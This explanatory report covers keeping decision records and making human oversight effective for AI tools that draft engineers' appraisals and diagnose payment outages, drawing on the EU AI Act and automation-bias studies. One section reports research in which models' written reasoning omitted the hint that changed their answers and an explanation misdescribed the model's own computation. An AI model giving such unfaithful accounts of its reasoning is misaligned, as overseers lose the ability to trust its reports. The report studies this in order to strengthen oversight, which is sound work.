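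However, disagreement between managers can reveal a mistake that a single tool could repeat unnoticed. The favourable experiments also gave the raters most of the relevant information, whereas Example A's tool reads only what the company recorded, and engineers can change those records once they know what counts. Better models may read the records more accurately, but they can't recover unrecorded work.

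| Use | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| Forecasting a team's delivery date | Use it if it beats both baselines on later projects |
| Rating a defined piece of work against a marking guide | Use it as a second opinion, after testing it against several experts |
| Drafting appraisals | Use it only if the team lead records a judgement first and checks every statement |
| Suggesting assignments | Use stated skills and availability, with some random choice and regular checks on who gets career-building work |
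| Scoring an engineer's whole year | Limit it to feedback that only the engineer sees, which is still high-risk under point 4(b) of the AI Act |
| Setting pay or choosing people for promotion or redundancy | Do not use the scores |

A company that wants to go further with yearly scores should first run them in shadow mode for a full appraisal cycle. Managers complete their appraisals without seeing the scores. Outside reviewers then assess the engineers on whom the managers and the tool disagree most, and a random sample of those on whom they agree. If the reviewers agree with the managers as often as with the tool, the company has no reason to show managers the scores.

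## Keeping records that let a recommendation be traced

A shadow-mode trial needs a copy of every output, saved before anyone knows whether the output was right. Once a tool is in daily use, the company needs such copies to settle disputes. An engineer may challenge an appraisal months later, after the supplier has replaced the model and the source systems have deleted their old data.

### What to record

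For each recommendation, the company should save:

- the inputs and the period they cover;
- the versions of the model, the prompt and the surrounding software;
- every query the tool made and the result, including failures;
- the evidence cited for each finding;
- the stated confidence;
- who saw the output, and when;
- what they decided, and why.

The company has to save the output itself, because a language model can respond differently to the same input even when the versions are known. It also has to save the responses to the tool's queries, since a later change in permissions or settings can alter what the same query returns. For their agent Diviner, Ghosh and colleagues also fix the library of past incidents at one version per investigation, so later corrections cannot silently change what the agent had to work with.

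Automatic logs tend to leave out people's roles and reasoning. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* (2026) argues that logs of inputs, outputs, tool calls and model versions are not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. The engineer on call should write down her reason when she decides, because it is hard to tell a lucky guess from sound judgement once payments are working again. Staff should be able to add corrections to a record but not overwrite it.

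In Example A, the company also has to record lists. If the head of engineering opens only the thirty lowest-scoring files, the record should contain the sorted list and the files she opened.

### A record for Example B

This invented record covers one diagnosis on the payment platform.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | B-4471, sent on 3 November 2026 at 14:13 |
| Trigger | Alert at 14:02: card payment failures above 5% |
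| Inputs | Logs, metrics and traces from 30 services, 13:30 to 14:10; list of changes since 12:00 |
| Versions | Model build of 14 October; prompt 37; agent software 5.2; incident library of 1 November |
| Query 1: timeouts by service | Data returned: authorisation service rose from 0.2% to 31% at 13:57 |
| Query 2: changes to that service | Data returned: configuration C-881 reached 12 of its 20 servers at 13:55 |
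| Query 3: database connection errors, 13:50 to 14:05 | Timed out after 30 seconds: no evidence |
| Query 4: the same question in three shorter periods | Valid empty result: no errors |
| Query 5: timeouts with and without C-881 | Data returned: 52% on the 12 servers with it, 0.2% on the other eight |
| Findings | C-881 caused the timeouts (queries 1, 2 and 5); database connection errors did not (query 4, for 13:50 to 14:05 only) |
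| Still open | Whether there is a second fault |
| Stated confidence | 78%, calibrated on earlier release faults |
| Advice | Undo C-881 |
| Seen by | Engineer on call, 14:14; her own note at 14:06 suspected the authorisation service |
| Decision and reason | Undid C-881 at 14:20, because her own comparison of the servers gave the same pattern |
| Outcome | Timeouts back to 0.2% by 14:24; two reviewers confirmed the cause on 6 November |

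### A record for Example A

The second record covers a drafted appraisal. The team lead rated the work before opening the draft.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Recommendation | A-0318, draft appraisal of engineer 052, 12 October 2026 |
| Inputs | 64 tickets and 210 code-review comments, 1 October 2025 to 30 September 2026 |
| Deliberately left out | Incident records, chat, amount of AI use, reasons for absence |
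| Operating conditions | At least nine months of ordinary work: met, with 11 |
| Versions | Model build of 14 October 2025; prompt 12; marking guide 4 |
| Query 1: ticket system | Data returned |
| Query 2: five code repositories | Data returned from four; the fifth refused access: no evidence about work there |
| Evidence cited | 17 of 18 statements cite a ticket or comment; statement 12, "rarely reviews colleagues' code", cites nothing |
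| Stated confidence | None, because the company has no way to calibrate it |
| Lead's earlier judgement | 9 October: above expectations, for design work and for mentoring two new colleagues |
| Seen by | Team lead, 12 October; engineer 052, 19 October |
| Decision and reason | Lead deleted statement 12, because most of the engineer's reviews are in the fifth repository; added the mentoring; kept the rating |
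| Engineer's response | Corrected one project date, which the lead accepted |
| Passed on | Final appraisal only; the head of engineering did not receive the draft |

Without the entry for the refused query, the lead might have taken statement 12 as a fair criticism.

### Diviner's evidence rules

Both records borrow from the rules that Ghosh and colleagues built into Diviner. The model chooses what to investigate and interprets the results, but ordinary code decides what counts as evidence. An investigation goes through these steps:

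1. The agent states a question, the system to query, a time window and the result it expects.
2. The code checks the request, attaches a deadline and sends it to the monitoring service.
3. The code classifies the response as one of the four outcomes in the table below.
4. If the response is valid, the code stores it as an evidence record, with its source, scope, time range and the step that requested it. Text written by the model never goes into this store.
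5. The model writes a finding, which consists of an interpretation and a confidence level, and cites at least one evidence record.
6. The agent marks each hypothesis as supported, refuted or unresolved, and leaves conflicting evidence visible.
7. A separate review agent compares the proposed conclusion with the records. It turns unsupported claims into questions for further checks, up to a fixed number of rounds. If gaps remain, Diviner returns a partial assessment that lists them.

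| Outcome of a query | What it can establish | In Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Data returned | It can support or refute a hypothesis, once the code has checked source and scope | Timeouts rose at 13:57 |
| Valid empty result | It can count against a hypothesis, but only for what the query asked | No connection errors between 13:50 and 14:05, which leaves 13:45 open |
| Invalid or refused request | Nothing | The agent lacks permission to read a log |
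| Timeout, rate limit or service failure | Nothing | The metrics server does not reply |

Keeping evidence apart from generated text stops a guess from being treated as a fact. For example, an agent might write "database looks healthy" in its notes before checking, then reread the notes ten steps later and build on that claim. Diviner's rules would require an evidence record for the claim, and none exists. Similarly, past incidents can suggest a hypothesis but cannot support a finding about the current failure.

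Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that these rules can't stop an agent from choosing the wrong query or misreading a valid result. But the rules do let people find such mistakes afterwards. It is uncertain whether they also make reports better grounded, because Diviner showed no clear gain in groundedness over a plain agent running on the same model. The version Meta uses in daily operations scored 11 points higher than the plain agent (95% interval 7 to 13), but it differed from that agent in too many ways to attribute the gain to the evidence rules.

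### How a timed-out query produces a false diagnosis

Suppose the fault on 3 November had been that the database ran out of connections, and the configuration change at 13:55 was harmless. The agent queries for connection errors, but the overloaded database is slow to report its metrics and the query times out. Badly written software then gives the agent an empty list, as it would if there were no errors.

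The agent concludes that the database is healthy. The only possible cause left is the recent change, C-881, so the agent names it in its report. The engineer undoes the change, waits for the servers to restart and finds that payments are still failing. She has lost 15 minutes, and because the agent ruled out the database, she may look there last.

Queries about a failing component are often the ones most likely to fail, so an agent that treats a failed query as an all-clear tends to rule out the part that is broken. Suppose the database and the configuration are equally likely causes before the query, and the query times out 60% of the time if the database is at fault and 5% of the time if the configuration is. After a timeout, the probability that the database is at fault is 0.6/(0.6 + 0.05), or 92%, but the agent would conclude that the database is fine.

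Diviner doesn't count the timeout as evidence for or against the database hypothesis. This is sensible because few companies know these percentages for their own systems, and a timeout may just mean that the metrics server is busy. The agent should keep the hypothesis open and check it another way, such as by querying shorter periods, as in query 4, or by trying to open a connection.

### Why a written explanation is not a record

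A diagnostic report usually includes an explanation of how the agent reached its answer. The model generates this explanation the same way it generates any other text, and the explanation is not guaranteed to match the computation that produced the answer.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one option. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time.

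In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues, also at Anthropic, compared a model's explanation of its answer with its internal activity. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku used one pathway to estimate the rough size of the sum and another to work out its last digit. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. Newer models have replaced all of these, and some may explain their answers more accurately, but a buyer would need test results to know.

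In Example B, the hint might be an old incident in the library that was also traced to a bad configuration. The agent could settle on the same cause, then write a tidy argument from today's metrics without mentioning the old incident. The engineer should therefore judge the diagnosis by whether the cited evidence supports it. The log doesn't reveal the model's reasoning either, but it contains the data she needs for that check.

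Rerunning the tool on an edited record, as in the tests of Example A's scores, can show whether an input affected an answer. Suppose an appraisal file includes last year's rating, but the tool's draft appraisal cites only this year's tickets. Testers delete the old rating and run the tool ten times on each version of the file. If the drafts produced without the rating are consistently more favourable, the rating influenced the appraisal even though the draft didn't cite it.

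### Logging and explanation duties

The European Commission's *Article 12* page gives the AI Act's main logging rule, which is that high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their life. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article lists minimum log contents, such as the time of each use and the people who verified the results, only for remote biometric identification. For Example A, the provider has to work out what level of traceability is appropriate.

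Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on providers* gives the same period. The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the same minimum for deployers, unless other law, particularly data protection law, requires otherwise. If a vendor hosts the tool, the employer may control very few of the logs, so the employer's contract with the vendor should guarantee access to them.

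Six months is too short a time to keep logs for appraisals. The log behind the draft of 12 October could disappear on 12 April. If the company used that appraisal to choose people for redundancy in May, the engineer could no longer check how the tool had contributed.

Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions based on the output of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. The right applies when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right excludes critical infrastructure, so it covers Example A but not the compressor station. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *What the EU AI Act Means for Staffing Businesses* (2026), deployers that fail to meet their high-risk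 duties can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The GDPR already gives a similar right when a decision is fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that the person must receive an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data, and that handing over a complex formula is not enough.

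An employer should base its explanation on the record and the manager's stated reasons. If the employer asks the model months later why an engineer got a low score, the model will generate new text that may have little to do with the original result. For engineer 052, the employer could explain that the tool drafted 18 statements from tickets and code reviews, and that the team lead, who had already rated the work, deleted one statement and kept the original rating.

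A standard with more detailed guidance on logging, ISO/IEC 24970, is still in preparation. It will set requirements for logging events in AI systems and provide a common model for the information in the logs (iTeh Standards, *prEN ISO/IEC 24970*). *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that it had reached its final draft. A related European standard, prEN 18229-1, was at the enquiry stage, when national standards bodies comment on a draft. DIN, the German standards body, also lists ISO/IEC 24970 as a final European draft on its project page, *Artificial intelligence*. The iTeh catalogue gives 14 June 2027 as the European publication date, less than six months before the logging duties begin for Example A. Companies building a tool now can use the draft as a checklist, but their log format should leave room for changes.

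### The Meta lawsuit and the problem of proof

The lawsuit over Meta's layoffs, *Does 1-26 v. Meta Platforms Inc.*, involves extensive data collection but very little access to evidence. ITPro's *Meta used a ‘constellation of internal artificial intelligence systems’ to target workers* quotes the complaint as alleging that the layoff list did not come from the "considered judgment of managers who knew the work". Meta disputes this. The suit challenges how Meta selected people for layoffs, not its monitoring of employees as such.

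The employees suing Meta have struggled to show what happened. Judge William Orrick observed that "they were not in the rooms where it happened", according to Reuters' *Meta employees’ lawsuit shows that if AI fires you* (2026). They lost access to Meta's systems on 20 May, as CNA's *US judge won't block Meta from laying off workers* reports, almost eight weeks before they sued. They must also pursue their main claims individually in confidential arbitration, so evidence that one employee obtains may never reach the others.

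An employer without records loses its best evidence that managers made up their own minds. To show this, it needs records of the decision, such as the lead's judgement of 9 October, rather than records of keystrokes. An employer might still conclude that keeping fewer records is safer. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and security executive, told ITPro he expects restrictions on AI in personnel decisions to make most organisations either conceal their use of it or return to other systems.

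### When incident records are used against engineers

Managers could use records created to repair a system to appraise engineers. For example, a manager could search the incident records for the name of the engineer who wrote configuration C-881 before deciding on her pay. This may make the payment tool high-risk under the AI Act, and it gives engineers a reason to keep quiet. Suppose the engineer realises at 14:03 that C-881 is probably the cause of an incident. If she speaks up, the engineer on call could undo it by 14:10, but if she fears for her bonus and waits for the tool, payments fail for another ten minutes. She may also leave useful details out of the incident review, which is later used to check the tool's answers in testing.

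The numbers would often mislead the manager anyway. An engineer who causes four outages in 200 changes has a lower failure rate (2%) than one who causes one outage in 20 changes (5%), but looks four times worse on a count of outages. Engineers who take on the riskiest services would look bad even on failure rate.

The engineer on call faces a similar problem, since the record contains her decision and her reasons. If her manager counts how often she rejected correct advice, following the tool is the safest choice for her career, and her review of its advice is then worth very little.

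A manager can fairly object that the incident process should not protect an engineer who repeatedly ignores safety checks. In aviation, EU Regulation 376/2014 bars employers from penalising staff on the basis of the safety occurrences they report, except for wilful misconduct or a manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk. A company can adopt the same exception and have someone outside the engineer's management line decide when it applies.

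Secrecy makes the fear worse. Benjamin Granger, a psychologist at Qualtrics, warns in Human Resources Director's *Employee monitoring vs listening* (2026) that employers who collect workplace data without explaining its use lose trust immediately and need years to rebuild it. Qualtrics sells software for gathering employees' views, so he has a commercial interest, but telling engineers in advance who can read an incident record takes almost no effort.

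### Access, purpose and deletion

The company should decide separately for each part of a record who can access it, what it may be used for and when it will be deleted. The retention periods below are suggestions, and local law may require different ones.

| Part of the record | Who can read it | Permitted purpose | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries, evidence and versions in Example B | Platform engineers and testers | Diagnosis, replay and testing | After two years |
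| Link between a change and its author | Engineer on call and incident reviewers | Getting the author's help | 30 days after the review |
| Name of the engineer on call | Incident reviewers | Checking how people use the advice | After six months; the decision and reason stay |
| Appraisal draft, evidence and decision in Example A | The engineer, the team lead and whoever hears appeals | Appraisal and disputes about it | When the time limit for claims has passed; at least four years in California |

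The system that stores the records should enforce these limits, because a written rule alone about what the records may be used for does not stop a manager from searching incident records before deciding on pay.

Example A needs a technical barrier as well. Its tool reads the ticket system, where many companies also keep incident tickets, so outages could affect an engineer's score without any manager deciding that they should. The company has to exclude incident tickets from the tool's inputs and check the exclusion by adding an invented outage to a copy of an engineer's record, which should not change the score.

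Removing a name from the incident record only partly protects the author, because anyone with access to the code repository can look up who wrote C-881. The company should therefore log who opens incident records. It should also have the works council or another employee representative check that log for activity that needs an explanation, such as twelve searches for one engineer's changes in the week before appraisals.

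The company also has to stop deleting records when a dispute begins. If engineer 052 challenges her appraisal, the company should keep everything relevant until the case ends, including the records of who read the appraisal, and give her a copy before she loses access to company systems.

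## Making human oversight effective and testing it

A decision record can show that the engineer on call read the AI tool's report, accepted it and gave a reason, but not whether she would have noticed if the report had been wrong. To find out, the company has to give her what she needs to disagree with the tool, then test her and the tool together.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. The oversight must aim to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and it must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the necessary measures into the product or specify them for the deployer to carry out. The people who oversee the system must be able to:

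- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output in any particular case;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 adds that the deployer must assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. In Example A, a team lead must therefore be able to discard a draft appraisal, and someone must be able to switch off the scoring. The payment tool in Example B is not normally high-risk, so the list is only a useful checklist there.

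The Act doesn't specify what share of errors the overseer has to catch. A company could warn its team leads about automation bias and still not know whether the warning changed anything. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, who study people and machines at Ohio State University, make a similar criticism in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). They write that Article 14 calls for human oversight but doesn't examine how AI affects the overseer's own decisions.

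### What the overseer needs

| Need | Engineer on call (Example B) | Team lead (Example A) |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Can diagnose the services without the tool, and knows which faults it tends to miss | Knows the engineer's work, including work that no system records |
| Time | Can compare servers before she has to act | Can check every statement in the draft |
| Independent information | Can query the monitoring system directly | Can read the work itself and ask colleagues about it |
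| Authority | Can reject the report without asking anyone | Can change both the text and the rating |
| No penalty | Her manager does not count her disagreements with the tool | Nobody expects her ratings to match the tool's |

Checking time is the easiest of these to calculate. If a draft appraisal contains 20 statements and each takes two minutes to check, a team lead with ten engineers needs almost seven hours to check all their appraisals. If the company allows her 15 minutes per appraisal, she can check about seven of the 20 statements. Siddique warns that managers who see an AI produce a draft in minutes have a reason to shorten the schedule. They can't tell from the finished work what the reviewers missed, so they may shorten the schedule again. The company should set a minimum checking time before launch.

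The way a tool presents its advice can also use up the time available to review it. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) examines a hypothetical assistant that proposes landing sequences to air traffic controllers. If its proposals take too long to understand, a controller may start ignoring them or follow them without understanding them. The paper also lists proposals that change too often as a failure. A payment diagnosis tool that named three different causes in five minutes would create the same problem, so each revised report should show which new evidence changed the diagnosis.

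Information is independent only if the tool did not select it. If the tool picks the wrong service and charts that service's errors, the engineer can study the chart carefully and still miss the fault.

If engineers risk a penalty for disagreeing with the tool, following it remains the safer choice for them. The *NAVIGATE‐AI Nursing Framework* recommends that nurses be able to override AI advice and raise concerns without fear of professional consequences. The EU's Platform Work Directive already prohibits digital labour platforms from dismissing or disciplining people for overseeing their automated systems. The directive does not cover the team leads in Example A, but their employer could adopt the same rule.

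### How often people follow wrong advice

The Ohio State researchers ran an experiment that resembles work in a control room. They had 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assess ten past intensive-care cases and rate their concern for each patient. The participants always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's estimate of the chance of an emergency, AI notes highlighting relevant data, both, or neither.

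The researchers measured how well the ratings separated emergencies from other cases. Compared with working without AI, participants did 53% to 67% better when the AI's predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A 100% drop would mean that the ratings no longer separated the two groups at all, and a larger drop would mean that participants worried more about the patients who were not in danger than about those who were.

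The notes did little to protect participants from wrong AI predictions. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance fell sharply even when the data shown beside a wrong prediction did not support that prediction. Most participants were undergraduates, so an experienced operator at the compressor station might be better at resisting bad advice.

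Pathologists doing a familiar task made fewer such errors. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. At least two weeks later, they assessed the same images again with an AI's estimate shown. An answer counted as right if it fell on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of DNA test. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments (7%), a person who had been right alone changed to a wrong answer that matched the AI's.

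The AI still brought the average estimate closer to the truth, from about 14 percentage points off to about 12. But people changed 38 right answers to wrong ones after wrong advice, and corrected only 29 wrong answers after right advice. A company that looked only at the average error would miss this. Some of the 38 changes may be ordinary inconsistency, because no group repeated the task without AI. A ten-second countdown did not make these right-to-wrong changes more common, but it raised their average error from 19 points to 28.

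The third experiment is further from engineering. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Each person classified ten aircraft as friendly or hostile within seconds, received advice presented as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change the answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time and the public did so 9.0% of the time.

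Those percentages include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the adjusted rates were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training may explain the difference. But the cadets also scored higher in practice rounds (77% right, against 52% for the public) and took part three years later. The statistical model adjusts for practice results but cannot isolate the effect of training. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected right advice in about 45% of rounds. That figure seems to include people whose first answer already matched the advice, so it is poor evidence of distrust.

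The largest trial involved an even simpler job, annotating data. In this randomised experiment, cited in the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions as they annotated. They corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when corrections took extra effort or when they viewed AI favourably. Annotating data is very different from diagnosing an outage, but the finding about effort matters for any tool that lets people accept a suggestion with one click but makes them fill in a form to reject it.

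There is less evidence from engineers. InfoQ's *AI Is Transforming Incident Response* applies the same warning to software outages, citing research in which misleading diagnoses left people worse off than having no AI, but it does not describe a trial with on-call engineers. A company should therefore treat all these percentages as reasons to run its own test, not as estimates for its own staff.

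### Why experts do better on their own work

Automation bias tends to look weaker when researchers study experts doing their normal jobs. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, examined why published results conflict. Many of the studies that found the bias hired online workers for tasks such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. These workers knew little about the subject and earned more by finishing quickly. Two other studies recruited people with relevant expertise but gave them tasks unlike their normal work. Three studies of experts on realistic tasks found much weaker evidence of the bias, and four more found none.

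Experts can compare the advice with their own knowledge and have a reason to care about the result. The type of task may also matter, because many of the studies that found automation bias asked people to predict the future, which is harder than checking what has already happened.

This is encouraging for an engineer who knows the authorisation service well, but less so for a colleague covering an unfamiliar service at three in the morning. In Example A, a team lead who has worked with an engineer all year resembles the experts in these studies. The head of engineering, who may know little about most of the 120 people whose scores she sees, has much less to compare the scores with.

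### Why a better tool may get less scrutiny

An overseer's attention also depends on how good she thinks the tool is. Dell'Acqua explains this with a simple model in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. A recruiter can accept the AI's advice or check it, which takes effort but always leads to the right decision. She checks only if the chance that the advice is wrong outweighs the effort of checking.

Suppose a right decision is worth 1 point to a user, and the effort of checking the tool's advice takes away 0.2. If the tool is right 75% of the time, the 25% risk of error justifies the effort, so she checks and always decides correctly. If the tool is right 85% of the time, the risk is too small to justify checking, so she accepts the advice and is wrong 15% of the time. Her accuracy approaches 100% again only when the tool is nearly perfect.

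Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters, who each reviewed 44 applications for a software engineering job. They judged the candidates' mathematical ability, which an international skills test had already measured. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, recruiters worked either without AI or with a tool that was about 99%, 85% or 75% accurate, and they knew which group they were in. Those with the 75% tool chose more accurately than those with the 85% tool. They also spent longer on each application and were less likely to follow the AI automatically.

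Experienced recruiters accounted for most of the effect. Their independence helped them improve on weak advice, but it also led them to do worse than inexperienced colleagues when the advice was very good. Of these experiments, this one is closest to Example A, although the recruiters' task had a measured right answer, which an engineer's yearly contribution lacks.

The company should retest its engineers whenever a new model makes the tool more accurate, because they may check the new version's output less.

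### The joint error rate

The error rate that matters in use combines the tool's mistakes that people accept with its right answers that they reject. If the tool is wrong in a share *e* of cases, people accept a share *a* of its errors, and they reject a share *r* of its right answers, then:

joint error = *e* × *a* + (1 − *e*) × *r*

Suppose the tool is wrong 20% of the time, and engineers accept 30% of its errors and reject 5% of its right answers. The joint error rate is 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 10%. Other values of these three rates can give very different results.

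| Situation | Tool wrong | Errors accepted | Right answers rejected | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The example above | 20% | 30% | 5% | 10% |
| Engineers accept everything | 20% | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| Engineers distrust the tool | 20% | 10% | 30% | 26% |
| Better tool, same checking | 10% | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |
| Better tool, less checking | 10% | 70% | 5% | 11.5% |

In the third row, engineers catch nine in ten of the tool's errors and still do worse than if they had accepted all of its output. In the last row, the tool makes half as many mistakes as before, but the joint error is higher because engineers have become less vigilant.

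The company should compare the joint error with how often engineers are wrong when they work alone on the same incidents. A joint error of 10% is an improvement if engineers alone are wrong 15% of the time, but if they are wrong only 8% of the time, the tool makes decisions worse even though engineers catch most of its errors. Mollick describes such a case at Boston Consulting Group, where consultants solved a problem 84% of the time alone but only 60% to 70% of the time with AI. The researchers had chosen a problem that the AI would get wrong, so the result shows how much harm bad advice does but does not measure how often the AI gives it.

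The formula assumes that anyone who rejects a wrong answer then finds the right one. That holds for a yes-or-no question but not for an outage with many possible causes. If engineers find the true cause only 85% of the time after rejecting a wrong report, the joint error in the example rises from 10% to about 12%. The formula also counts every mistake equally, so the compressor station should calculate the joint error separately for real leaks.

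### Drills with known wrong advice

The company needs drills to measure *a* and *r*, because in daily work it often doesn't find out which reports were wrong until much later, if ever. Asking engineers whether the tool helps them is no substitute. Morey, Rayo and Woods cite a 2025 trial by the AI evaluator METR in which software developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. The tools have improved greatly since then, but engineers could still misjudge how much they help.

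For Example B, suppose the company has 12 on-call engineers and saves the data from 20 incidents with known causes. Every engineer works on all 20. For each incident, six engineers receive the tool's report and six do not, and the groups change from one incident to the next. This gives 120 attempts with a report and 120 without. The report is wrong for four of the 20 incidents, and the engineers do not know which.

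The wrong reports should be ones the tool actually produced during earlier tests. Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI for the same reason, so that participants would face realistic errors. At least one report should miss a second fault, because people also fail by not looking for what the tool didn't mention. The aircraft experiment could not measure that kind of failure. The results with reports might look like this:

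| Report | Engineer followed it | Engineer rejected it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 7 | 17 | 24 |
| Right | 91 | 5 | 96 |

The engineers made 12 mistakes in 120 attempts, a joint error of 10%, assuming they found the cause after rejecting a wrong report. They caught 17 of the 24 wrong reports, or 71%. The payment tool's existing criterion requires the server comparison to catch at least 80%, so the company cannot yet let engineers rely on the reports. It should next examine the seven wrong reports they missed. If the engineers skipped the comparison, the software could keep the "undo" button inactive until they open it. If they misread the comparison, they need training or a clearer display.

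Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the share of wrong reports accepted runs from about 15% to 49%. The true uncertainty is greater because all 24 results come from four reports, and one very persuasive report could account for most of the failures. If the engineers without reports made 18 mistakes in 120 attempts, the apparent improvement from 15% to 10% could also be due to chance. The company should add new incidents every few months and combine the results.

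Morey, Rayo and Woods advise reporting results separately for cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. At the compressor station, the most important drill gives the operator simulated readings from a real leak and a report that blames a drifting detector. The station fails the drill if the operator would send a technician in without a portable detector reading, however well the operator does on the other alarms.

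In Example A, ten team leads could each review an invented engineer's file and a draft appraisal in which two of the 20 statements are false and one major project is missing. The company would then count how many leads find each problem. It should never plant a false statement in a real appraisal or a false diagnosis in a live outage, because any harm would be real. Staff should know that drills take place, and managers should see only the team's results.

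### What an acceptance rate can and cannot show

In the drill above, engineers accepted 98 of the 120 reports, or 82%. That rate alone is weak evidence of how well they judged the reports. Suppose a tool is right 90% of the time and two teams each accept 90% of its reports. The first team accepts every right report and rejects every wrong one, so its joint error is zero. The second team accepts reports at random. It accepts 90% of the wrong reports (9% of all reports) and rejects 10% of the right ones (another 9%), so its joint error is 18%.

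A high acceptance rate may mean that the tool is nearly always right, or that people are accepting its errors. A target for overrides wouldn't solve this, because engineers could meet it by rejecting good advice.

Larwood and colleagues suggest monitoring operators for unusual patterns of acceptance, which is reasonable if the company treats a pattern as a reason to investigate. For example, team leads might suddenly start approving draft appraisals in two minutes instead of 30. The drafts may have improved, or the leads may have run out of time. Reviewing a random sample of those appraisals would show which.

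### Which interface measures help

Asking people to judge before they see the advice has the best support. Ziadeh and Knoche report that people rely more on AI when they see its recommendation before forming a view. In studies where people formed a hypothesis first, they used AI more appropriately and made more accurate decisions. These results support having the on-call engineer note her own suspicion before opening the report.

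Siddique's paper on the "competence shadow", the narrowing of an engineer's thinking after she reads an AI's analysis, gives illustrative numbers for how the order of work affects the results. In its example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety problems in a system, and the AI alone finds 65%. Together they find only 68% if she starts from the AI's draft, but 90% if she finishes her own analysis first and then asks the AI to look for gaps.

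These figures come from Siddique's theoretical model, whose formula for the human-first method assumes that the human never abandons a correct finding after seeing the AI's answer. But the pathologists abandoned correct findings in 38 assessments, and the cadets also changed right answers to wrong ones, although both groups had judged first. Writing down a first view is worth the small effort, but drills are still needed.

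The evidence on showing rival causes is mixed. In some of the studies that Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed, people who saw evidence against a recommendation felt better informed and considered it for longer. Another study found no such benefit and suggested that the extra material only added to the workload. The Ohio State experiment may help explain why. The AI's prediction appeared as a solid red bar, which Rayo said overwhelmed any effect the notes had. A diagnostic report should therefore not put one cause in a large headline and the alternatives in small print. It could show the two most likely causes at the same size, with a check that would distinguish them, such as "If the configuration is at fault, the eight servers without it will be healthy." The drills can test whether this works for on-call engineers.

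These studies give less direct support for requiring a stated reason, and the annotation trial suggests that the requirement could backfire if it applies only to rejections, because accepting then becomes the easier choice. The company should require the same short note for both. The note should name a piece of evidence the engineer looked up herself, not just say "Agree with the report."

A label describing the tool's quality can also mislead. In the aircraft experiment, cadets changed their answers after 8.5% of recommendations from an adviser described as extensively tested, and after 4.6% from one described as still in testing. Kahn and colleagues had assigned right and wrong advice at random, so cadets could not tell from the description whether a particular answer was correct, although the researchers interpret the difference as good calibration. A "validated" badge on every report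 could make engineers accept more of the wrong ones.

### Keeping the skill to disagree

An overseer who stops practising will eventually be unable to tell good advice from bad. InfoQ describes a "Leftover Principle", in which automation takes over routine work and leaves people with the unusual and difficult cases. If 12 engineers share 120 incidents a year, each handles ten. If the tool comes to handle 80% of those incidents, each engineer handles two, and those two are harder than average. Engineers may also join an incident only after the tool has done the early investigation, and so know less about what is happening.

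This is an argument rather than a measurement, but the company can measure the effect itself. In each round of drills, the attempts made without a report show how well engineers diagnose faults unaided. If their error rate rises from 15% to 25% over two years, they are losing skill. The rise would also make the tool look better, because a 10% error rate for engineers using the tool would then be 15 points below the unaided rate instead of five. The company should therefore keep the first year's unaided rate as a permanent baseline.

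To keep their skills, engineers need regular practice without the tool. InfoQ recommends simulations and "game days", on which a team responds to a staged failure. In medicine, the University of York lists training in core clinical skills and in AI's limits as a safety requirement against over-reliance. Team leads need practice too, and each could write two or three appraisals a year from the original work, without an AI draft.

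### Independent review and appeal for engineers

A manager's review of an AI-drafted appraisal is independent only if she judges the work before she sees the draft or the score. Seeing a figure can strongly influence even an expert. In the pathology experiment, a statistical model of people's final estimates put a weight of 0.55 on their own earlier estimate and 0.44 on the AI's. A team lead who weighted ratings the same way would change her own rating of 80 to about 66 after seeing the tool's 50.

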